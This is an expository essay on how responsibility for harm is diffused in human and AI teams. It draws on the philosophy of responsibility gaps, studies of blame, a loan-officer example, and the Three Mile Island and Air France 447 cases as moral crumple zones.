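# How mixed human and AI teams diffuse moral responsibility for harmful outcomes

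## What is being shared when a human and an AI act together?

Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening or scattering of responsibility when several parties contribute to one outcome. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s among bystanders at emergencies. Political theorists have described something close to it in governments and large firms, where so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems to have made it. It takes a new form with AI systems, which now recommend loans and diagnoses, pick out military targets and steer cars, usually with a person at hand to decide, approve or step in. When someone gets hurt, it is often unclear which person should answer for it, and doubtful whether the machine can bear responsibility.

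Suppose a bank licenses a model that scores loan applications, and a loan officer reads each score and decides. A year later, an internal audit finds that the officer and the model together have been turning down qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The officer says she followed the workflow, the vendor says its model only recommended, and the compliance department can't find a single act that caused the harm. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) starts from almost exactly this case. The software is decision support, which means it recommends while a human formally decides. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, as distinct from the developer that built it. The refusals are an ethical violation, an outcome that breaks a moral or legal norm.

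### Four senses of "responsible"

Asking whether the loan officer is responsible can mean different things. Causal responsibility means only having contributed to the outcome, as the officer, the model, the engineers who picked its training data and the manager who signed the licence all did. Role responsibility means having the duties of a position, such as the officer's duty to read the file or compliance's duty to test the model for bias. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate person to blame or praise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that draws these distinctions, illustrates the difference between causing harm and deserving blame with a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She causes their deaths even if she drops it because a fly in her eye makes her stumble, but she deserves blame if she drops it on purpose.

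Legal responsibility concerns whom the law can make pay or stop, and a company can bear it without anyone first finding a blameworthy person inside it. The student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office alleged that Earnest had trained its underwriting models on arbitrary human decisions and had failed to test them for disparate impact, which is a heavier burden on a protected group, whether or not the lender intended it. One model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's school, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The company answered for both its staff and its software, and the announcement does not single out any underwriter or engineer.

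The law can also change while the facts stay the same. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that drops disparate impact from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the following month, the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports. Under such a rule, a bank whose model unintentionally disadvantages a group can stop being liable under that act, but its moral position is unchanged because the model, the officer and the refused applicants are the same.

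### Control, knowledge and the machine

Accounts of moral responsibility differ, but most share a few conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three: the person had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, could know and weigh the likely consequences, and chose freely. Causal influence and free choice both bear on whether the person could have changed the outcome, so the three conditions can be reduced to two, control and knowledge.

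Control and knowledge both come in degrees. The officer has no control over applications that the system rejects before they reach her desk. She has some control over the rest, though less if her manager questions every override. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that somebody else fixed the options, and that having few options changes what a person is responsible for but doesn't remove the responsibility. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, an executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this test, "nobody understood the model" is a weak excuse for the bank's head of lending, because bias against protected groups is a familiar fault in lending and checking for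 it was somebody's job.

According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers think the model itself can't deserve the blame, at least in the case of current computer systems. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a target of blame must be capable of being affected, mentally or physically, by others' reactions, and a scoring model isn't. This capacity isn't enough by itself, since dogs feel pain but nobody holds a dog responsible for tipping over a vase with its tail. Other critics argue that a program doesn't understand the information it processes, or that its engineered origins rule out the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

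Whether an AI can share moral responsibility is less obvious for a language model than for a credit score, because a language model can discuss right and wrong fluently. Such a model typically writes by drawing each next piece of text from a learned probability distribution. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that drawing text this way is not choosing, because the model doesn't own its outputs as commitments or act for reasons.

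Some philosophers disagree, though much of what they defend concerns machines that engineers might build one day. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an accommodating camp, which holds that a sufficiently complex functional organisation would be enough for moral agency, and a sceptical camp, which requires consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. The philosopher Christian List thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have engineered them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers the liability to another party. According to the encyclopedia, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, so that people can correct or delete a misbehaving system without supposing that it deserved anything. This distinction fits the loan case quite well, because the bank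 can and should retrain the model, but doing so doesn't give the refused applicants anyone to be angry with.

### The human's place beside the system

The officer's control and knowledge depend heavily on her role. In the original example she decides on advice, granting or refusing each application after the model scores it. She might instead approve each action, so that the system drafts a refusal but sends nothing until she clicks. She might be a human monitor, a person who watches an AI system's outputs or actions and stops or corrects them when necessary. Refusals then go out unless she intervenes, so a moment's inattention can let one through, whereas it would delay one if she were an approver. Or she might delegate, which means giving the system a task to carry out on her behalf, such as clearing the week's applications, and checking the results afterwards.

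*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a finer scale for agents, which are AI systems that take actions in a software environment. Each level gives the user a different role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step. If they are right, whoever sets the officer's role also decides how much harm she can prevent, and takes on some responsibility for any harm the role leaves her unable to prevent.

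Users also seem to change roles as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. More actions therefore go ahead before any human has agreed to them, though the change may be sensible.

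### Bystanders and many hands

The classic evidence on diffusion of responsibility comes from an experiment involving only people. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) placed each of 72 New York University students alone in a small room for what was supposedly an intercom discussion of college life. The other voices were recordings, including one of a student who mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, begging for help before going quiet. Participants believed that no one else, one other student or four others could hear this, and they could not find out what anyone else was doing. Of those who thought only they could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. Average response times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds, respectively.

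Darley and Latané proposed that the pressure to act and the potential blame for not acting were no longer focused on one person, and that each listener could assume someone else had already acted. The experiment is better evidence for the behaviour than for this explanation, because it timed the students' reports but did not directly measure how responsible they felt. Afterwards, the students said the presence of others had made no difference to them.

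The victim needs at least one listener to help. If each of $n$ listeners helps independently with probability $P$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-P)^n$. Calculated from the shares who had responded by the end of the fit, this chance is about 85% for one, two or five listeners, so four extra potential helpers added nothing. Only 13 students were in the condition with four others, so such a close match is probably partly luck. Still, an additional watcher protects people only to the extent that the others don't do less in response.

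People in organisations contribute to the harm instead of standing by, which makes the difficulty somewhat different. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) described it as the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little and it is hard to find an individual who is responsible for the result. The encyclopedia's example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability played a part. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them.

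Thompson thinks people give up too early on finding individuals responsible in such cases. If a clerk is excused because someone else would have done the same thing, every other clerk is excused too, and nobody is responsible. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly, because one person may well be responsible for the failure to test the bank's model before launch, even if no single person is responsible for "discriminatory lending". He concedes that the harm can still exceed the sum of the individual faults.

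Many parties can take part in a bank's lending decision. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes outside agencies that supply credit scores and a bank system that turns them into a green, yellow or red light. Front-desk staff had no authority to decide the clear green or red cases, and risk analysts mostly saw the yellow ones. No person or institution had a complete overview of the process. Most of the banks used fixed rules rather than AI, but some employees didn't know which their system used.

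### What a machine changes

Two officers who share a decision can each bear part of the blame for it. If an officer shares the decision with a model instead, the model may contribute much of the cause of a harm, but on the majority view it bears no moral responsibility. Either a person is responsible for the model's contribution or nobody is. The second case would leave a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which someone seems to owe an answer although nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

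Using AI also involves more people in a decision. According to the Attorney General, Earnest's models learned from earlier discretionary decisions, so the judgments of past underwriters could influence refusals they never saw. When software issues loans or benefits, according to the encyclopedia, discretion passes from the officials who deal with the citizen to the managers and programmers who turn rules into code. A badly chosen threshold affects applicants across the whole bank, rather than only those handled by one careless officer. Yet the people who set the threshold rarely meet an applicant, and that distance can weaken their sense of responsibility.

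The model is also not a fellow witness in Darley and Latané's sense. A human colleague might notice that something is wrong and say so unprompted, but the system checks for discriminatory patterns only if somebody built that check. An officer who assumes the system would have caught such a pattern may be relying on a check that doesn't exist.

### Felt, attributed and warranted responsibility

Felt responsibility is how responsible a participant thinks she is. Attributed responsibility is how much responsibility observers, courts or employers assign to her. Warranted responsibility is how much she deserves, given her control and knowledge. Questionnaires can measure how responsible people feel and whom they blame, but a claim about how much responsibility someone deserves has to be argued for.

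Suppose the bank triples the officer's caseload, leaving her forty seconds for each file. She has less control over the decisions, so her warranted responsibility falls. Her name is still on every refusal, so the auditors may blame her as much as before, and she may blame herself. She is then in a moral crumple zone, the position of a human who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. The manager who tripled the caseload now deserves more of the blame but may not feel responsible.

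Nyilasy and colleagues gave 601 people a story about discriminatory lending in which a human worked with either an AI or another person. Outside observers rated the human's responsibility at 64 on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI and 55 when it was a person. People who imagined themselves as the loan officer rated their own responsibility at 56 with an AI and 45 with a person. Both attributed responsibility and imagined felt responsibility were therefore higher with an AI teammate, although the task was the same and nothing in the story singled out the human as responsible.

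The extra self-blame may be partly warranted, although Nyilasy and colleagues regard it as unearned. If a model can't bear moral responsibility, the share that a human teammate would have carried must either pass to someone else or disappear. Some of it might properly fall on the officer, but there is at least as much reason to assign it to the bank and the developer.

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) reports that citizens assign more responsibility for algorithmic discrimination when the algorithm was developed in-house than when it came from outside. If bank customers think the same way, a bank can reduce the blame it receives by licensing its model from a vendor. The bank would still have chosen the model and decided how to check it. If the licence prevented it from inspecting the code, it would also have given up knowledge it had a duty to have.

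## Can harm be done for which nobody is responsible?

A bank that licenses its loan model may get less blame than it deserves, but in a responsibility gap nobody would deserve the blame. Matthias (2004) named this idea in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals set out what they will do in normal use. In his view, the manual thereby transfers control, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the usual way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

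Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, estimates how hard each stretch was to cross, and steers by these records until it falls into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it can't predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.

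The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He describes an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The aircraft's programmers may have warned the military that it could choose wrong targets, and they could not predict or control what it learned later. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the mission but did not pick the target. In Sparrow's view, the aircraft itself cannot deserve punishment either.

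Together, the two papers support an argument along these lines:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines cause harm through behaviour that no human controlled or could have foreseen.
3. So no human is responsible for that harm.
4. The machine isn't responsible for it either.
5. Yet the harm seems to call for someone to answer for it, as a landslide does not.
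6. So there are responsibility gaps.

Sparrow adds a moral premise (7), that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if typically nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks people owe it even to their enemies that someone can answer for their deaths, and that killing them when nobody can treats them like vermin.

Premise 2 applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can simply read, so engineers have to test it to find out what it does. If the bank fixes its loan model's weights before launch, those tests still apply to the model used on customers. If the model keeps learning in use, as the lift does, last month's tests may be out of date. Sparrow also limits his claim. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will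 land in the wrong place. He expected the gap to open as weapons gained more freedom to choose.

For premise 4, Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, restricting its movements or destroying it. He argues that none of these would count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it proved innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to fight in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to remain like child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but don't understand enough to deserve punishment.

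### What goes missing

Even if premises 1 to 4 are right, the sort of answer premise 5 demands still matters. For victims who need money, Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) points to insurance funds and to strict liability, under which a party pays for harm whether or not it was careless. He thinks the desire to punish is harder to satisfy. When an agent causes harm, people look for a culpable wrongdoer, and they will still do so as robots cause more of the harm. But neither the robots nor their makers will usually deserve such blame, so people will want to punish someone when there is no one they can rightly punish. Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

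Danaher's evidence includes experiments by Carlsmith and Darley, in which people tended to fit punishments to the offender's blameworthiness, even though some of them said they favoured deterrence. But he concedes that a strict believer in retribution has no grounds for objection, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. People want to attribute responsibility that nobody warrants, and this mismatch creates a risk of scapegoating. Even the robot could become the scapegoat. In studies Danaher cites, people held robots more responsible when they looked more human and less responsible when they explained what they were doing. A manufacturer could exploit both tendencies to avoid blame it deserved.

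People may want more than blame and punishment after a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias and Sparrow discuss one of at least four responsibility gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the wrong | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
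| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A welfare agency whose private contractor can't or won't explain its software's mistakes |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Soldiers who know the law but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully |

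Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. Trade secrecy, outsourcing and large bureaucracies can also produce them, some without any AI. In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) doubts that all four gaps belong under one name, because closing one can leave another open. For example, an explanation of a welfare decision may satisfy the public's right to know and still leave nobody to blame. That is a fair reason to treat the gaps as separate problems, but the list is still useful because a human monitor might fill some of them and not others.

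### Control over a risk

Several critics dispute premise 1. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure at the wheel, drives anyway, has one and badly injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him, but she is responsible because she knowingly took the risk. On this view, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in the same position. He can't tell which mistake it will make, but he knows that such weapons can kill civilians. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander without control over a particular harm can still control the risk of it, and that this is enough for responsibility.

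Whether anyone is responsible therefore depends largely on whether knowing the odds counts as foresight. Matthias thought it didn't. He argued that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against a particular error and so doesn't help settle who is responsible for it. His critics are more convincing on this point. People are routinely held responsible for risks whose exact outcome they couldn't predict, and Thompson's test for executives likewise depends only on whether mistakes of that kind were probable.

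But the reply doesn't eliminate every responsibility gap. The driver with epilepsy deserves blame because she took an unreasonable risk, whereas riding in an automated car with a better safety record than human drivers may be a reasonable one. If the car kills a cyclist, the rider is responsible for having chosen to use it, but it is hard to see why she would deserve blame for the death. The handbook chapter also concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences.

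Peter Königs attacks premise 2. By Da Silva's account, he calls the gap a "philosophical mirage" because AI systems don't really act independently of the people who build and use them. On this view, when an AI system does harm, the explanation is a developer's or user's recklessness or malice. This suggests a dilemma for anyone who believes in gaps. If somebody was careless, that person is responsible. If everybody took proper care, the harm looks like an ordinary accident, such as the collapse of a well-built bridge, and premise 5 fails because there is no wrong to answer for.

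Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap offers a way out of the dilemma, although he doubts that autonomous weapons create one. Da Silva lists its three conditions: a merely minimal agent acts, nobody is responsible for the act, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A landslide fails the first condition. Sparrow's aircraft arguably meets all three, because it selects surrendering soldiers and kills them for a reason. A loan model that assigns a bad score is much more like the bridge.

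### Many people, or one organisation

The step from premise 2 to the claim that no human is responsible may also be mistaken. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap reduces to one of two familiar problems. Either we look for responsible individuals and face the problem of many hands, or we give up on individuals and have to accept that a group can itself be a responsible agent.

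Even without AI, a group can make a decision that each of its members would have rejected. Da Silva relays an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which three employee-owners decide whether to take a pay cut to fund safety measures. The cut goes through only if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. If each member votes no on a different issue, every issue passes by two votes to one and the cut goes ahead, although each member's own votes would have led them to reject it. Employees who feel wronged can complain to the three members, but each can reply that their own votes implied rejecting the cut. Pettit's solution is to hold the company responsible as an agent in its own right.

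This answer is attractive in the bank's case, because the bank chose the model and the officer's role, and it can apologise, compensate the applicants and change its procedures. But it can't feel pain, so people who want someone to suffer for the discrimination will remain dissatisfied. Also, the problem of many hands isn't always a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. Its doors were open, a crew member was asleep, nobody had checked, and the design was poor. Several people were responsible, and it was difficult to work out how responsible each of them was. In a true gap, investigation couldn't settle the question, because nobody would be responsible. Llorca Albareda's argument succeeds only if apparent AI gaps turn out to be like the ferry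 case, or if the organisation itself can deserve the blame.

### Could a gap be harmless?

Other writers accept that gaps exist but deny that they matter much. Demirtas (2025) says the gap is inevitable, unproblematic and not new, which doesn't dispute premises 1 to 6 but challenges the alarm that usually follows them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue against Sparrow's premise 7. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that, for Simpson and Müller, society may accept some harms for which nobody is responsible, as it already does with bridges, if a technology lowers the total risk, keeps each person's risk as low as possible, and fails no more often than is technically unavoidable.

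*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that people can achieve the purposes of blame by other means. If a recruitment algorithm ignores women's applications, a programmer can repair it without anyone being punished, and a funeral can affirm a dead soldier's worth. John Danaher goes further, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In Da Silva's summary, some choices leave a victim with a real grievance whatever one decides, and giving such a choice to a machine can spare a person the anguish of making it.

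Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the question in dispute, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges. They also expect people who can regularly avoid blame to work less hard at preventing harm. This seems a serious objection to the repair example. A programmer can fix the algorithm, but someone needs a reason to look for the fault and pay for the work. Philosophical argument can't establish whether the lack of a culprit weakens that reason in practice.

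### Too many people who owe an answer

Premises 1 to 6 must all use "responsible" in the same sense, and Daniel Tigard's objection concerns that word. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he rejects both the pessimists who want to restrict AI because of the gap and the optimists who want to bridge it. According to Da Silva, and to Oimann and Tollon, he sees holding people responsible as a flexible practice that includes asking for their reasons as well as blaming them. If so, "nobody deserves blame" doesn't imply "nobody is responsible". Da Silva accepts that this removes some apparent gaps but notes that it can also create more, since each kind of responsibility could be missing on its own. A refused applicant who wants redress, for instance, won't be satisfied with a good explanation.

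Kiener proposes an exact rule in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). A person must answer for a harm, even if she was not at fault, if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. His model case is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. If the driver said the death had nothing to do with him, people would rightly find him callous. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he was taking care.

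Kiener imagines a self-driving car that accelerates and crashes. Carol is its lead engineer, and Dan operates it and has to monitor it. An anomaly in Carol's system and the settings Dan chose both made the car accelerate, and either alone would have been enough to cause the crash. Neither person was negligent. Kiener holds that each must answer for the whole crash, because another person's contribution is no excuse and someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible.

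In a variation, the car crashes only because two things happen together: Carol's software speeds the car up during a brief clearing in fog, and Dan's new fuel-saving tyres grip poorly on the wet road. Carol and Dan each still owe an answer, though perhaps a less pressing one, depending on how one measures a contribution to a joint cause. Testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants may owe answers too. Someone whose faulty backup system was never activated does not, since it didn't cause anything.

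So Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility where Matthias found a gap, and he thinks the difficulty is dealing with that abundance. Kasar (2025) also sees a problem but no gap. However, Kiener's rule leaves premise 1 intact if that premise concerns blame. He defines answerability so that it requires neither control nor fault, and he offers the lorry driver as support for the best explanation of such cases, not as decisive proof. After one crash, a dozen people could therefore owe the family an answer even if none of them deserved its anger. Each could give a truthful account, and the family might still not learn why the car sped up.

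Oimann and Tollon think the dispute repeats an older one. Before the philosopher Peter Strawson published "Freedom and Resentment" in 1962, most writers assumed that capacities such as free will make people responsible, and that this is why we should hold them responsible. Strawson started instead from our reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, and treated being responsible as being a proper object of them. Sparrow and Himmelreich both take the older view but disagree about whether anyone has the necessary control, while Tigard starts from Strawson's view. Oimann and Tollon found no author who combined Strawson's approach with a belief in responsibility gaps, which suggests that the dispute is partly about what responsibility is rather than what AI does.

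The choice between Sparrow's and Strawson's accounts of responsibility affects how much experiments on blame can show. If most people blame the monitor after a crash, Sparrow can treat this as a fact about opinion, whereas a follower of Strawson must give it more weight. But even on Strawson's account, the majority can be wrong. Small children would not become responsible if everyone began to blame them, so his followers usually require blame to be fitting as well as common. Both accounts must therefore distinguish between the responsibility people attribute and the responsibility that is warranted.

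### Adding a human monitor

The obvious remedy for a responsibility gap is to have a person check the machine and answer for its mistakes. Matthias argues that supervision fails when the machine has information the supervisor lacks or handles too many variables too quickly. A person could watch the controls for sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building all day and never be in a position to correct one. Matthias also rejects supervision for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because doctors would use it in places without an experienced pathologist, and nobody would need the machine if every machine could have its own expert. This argument is weaker, since a hospital may want both a specialist and a program.

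Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid his problem for a while. He expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up and as enemies learn to jam the link between weapon and operator. Approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. A fighter pilot might decide to fire because software has turned the radar data into an icon that marks an aircraft as hostile. The pilot makes the decision, but if the icon is wrong, someone still has to answer for that error. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concludes, in a similar case, that a soldier who orders a drone to fire on a person it has misidentified is responsible, but less so than if he had shot the same person with a pistol.

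Now suppose the bank makes its loan officer a monitor. In one month the model wrongly refuses 100 people. Thirty of their files contain a visible error, such as a misread income, and she has the time and authority to correct it. The other seventy look sound individually, and the discrimination appears only in a comparison of thousands of applications, which she never sees. Premise 2 is false for the thirty, because a person could have foreseen and prevented the harm. If she neglected those files, she deserves blame. But her appointment gave her neither knowledge of the discrimination in the other seventy nor control over it. Naming her as responsible for all 100 refusals does not make her any more responsible for those seventy than she was before.

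Da Silva reports Kiener's objection to filling responsibility gaps by pointing to a chief executive or a commander: either the person was already blameworthy, so there was no gap, or she wasn't, and her job title can't make her so. Appointing a monitor can escape this dilemma because it may change the facts, by giving the monitor information, time and the power to stop a refusal. It closes the gap only as far as it provides these things. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a volunteer could promise to answer for whatever the machine does, but such a promise doesn't give anyone control.

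The seventy refusals need not leave a responsibility gap, either. The bank's head of lending could have ordered the comparison, and its compliance staff or the vendor could have run it. By Himmelreich's reasoning, they controlled the risk even though they never saw the individual files, so they are better candidates for blame than the monitor. A gap in culpability would remain only if they had tested the model competently and nobody could have anticipated that kind of bias. That must be uncommon in lending, where people have known about discrimination for decades. It is easier to imagine with a new kind of system in an unfamiliar setting.

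The monitor does less to close the other gaps. If an applicant asks why the bank refused him, the monitor can truthfully say that she checked his file and saw nothing wrong, but this doesn't tell him why the model scored him as it did. Her appointment gives one person a clear duty to prevent harm, but that alone doesn't close the gap in active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include in that gap people who are unable to fulfil their duty, as well as people who don't know they have one. The officer with forty seconds for each file therefore still falls into it.

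## When does the nearest human take the blame for a machine's failure?

The loan officer with forty seconds for each file can't prevent most of the wrongful refusals, but her name is on all of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to shield the people inside from the full force. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the reverse, in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame, by accident or by design, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

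The idea grew out of a history of autopilots. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) describes how machines took over more and more of the flying while pilots kept the responsibility for accidents. In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic on a flight programme stored on punched cards, and most of the crew had so little to do that they read books. Yet US regulations still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have generally upheld this whether the pilot used the autopilot, misused it, left it off or acted on its faulty information. In one case, a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not switching on the autopilot.

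The rules for approving autopilots have a similar effect. The design must give pilots three seconds to correct a malfunction after noticing it in cruise, and one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting these figures. An autopilot that hands over control within the rules has officially worked correctly, so if the plane then crashes, only the pilot is left to blame. The legal record is mixed, though. Manufacturers have lost cases when physical evidence of a defect survived the crash, and an airline is usually legally responsible for its pilots. The company may therefore pay the damages while the pilot takes the public blame, which is Elish's main concern.

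### Three Mile Island

Elish's nuclear case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The automatic systems shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as designed. But a maintenance worker had left valves on the backup line closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away.

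The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps that were still running. By Elish's account, the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

The operators had real control, since they switched off pumps that might have kept the accident small, but they lacked knowledge because the instruments misled them. The plant's managers had more control and more knowledge. They knew the clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks but kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

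The blame did not follow this division. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it primarily to human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems and recommended better control rooms, but it wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The managers' decisions were human failures too, but Elish points out that the phrase "human error" generally refers to operators and leaves out designers.

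### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but one of the two copilots pulled it up.

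Several features of the aircraft made this mistake harder to notice. Each pilot had a separate control stick and couldn't feel the other's movements, so at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose brought the readings back into range and set off the warning again, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the probes froze.

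The copilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated Airbuses and had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Still, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and recovering from a stall is a basic flying skill. Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover.

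France's accident investigators, the BEA, state in their *Final Report* (2012) that their sole objective is to improve safety. They list the frozen probes, the crew's responses, the training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes. American news outlets opened their stories with the pilots. CNN's story didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the probes, though not yet on this aircraft.

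French courts took much longer and reached a different result. A trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). In its list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court explicitly rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident.

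| Party | What it could have done | What it knew or should have known | Blame in US press, 2012 | Blame on appeal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilots | Lower the nose | The stall warning, amid conflicting alarms and without the relevant training | Most | None |
| Airbus | Display the cause of the fault at once, introduce a stall recovery procedure, warn airlines urgently | Earlier probe failures, whose seriousness it underrated | Little | Guilty |
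| Air France | Train crews for this failure and act on their reports | Repeated icing incidents among its crews in 2008 and 2009 | Little | Guilty |

The appeal court seems to have gone too far the other way in holding the two companies solely culpable. It listed their faults as indirect contributions to a situation in which the crash could happen, which is compatible with the pilots having contributed too. The earlier incidents gave the companies warning, but they also showed that crews could survive, though perhaps in easier conditions. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, noting that the ruling contradicted both the acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at the trial.

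### Comparing control with blame

These cases suggest a test. For each party $i$, let $p_i$ be the fraction of the harm that would not have happened if that party had taken reasonable care, given its training, time, authority and information. Reasonable care includes finding out what the job requires one to know, so an executive can't lower $p_i$ by not asking. If $b_i$ is the share of the blame the party gets, its excess blame is roughly

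$$b_i-\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

and an operator with a large excess is in a moral crumple zone.

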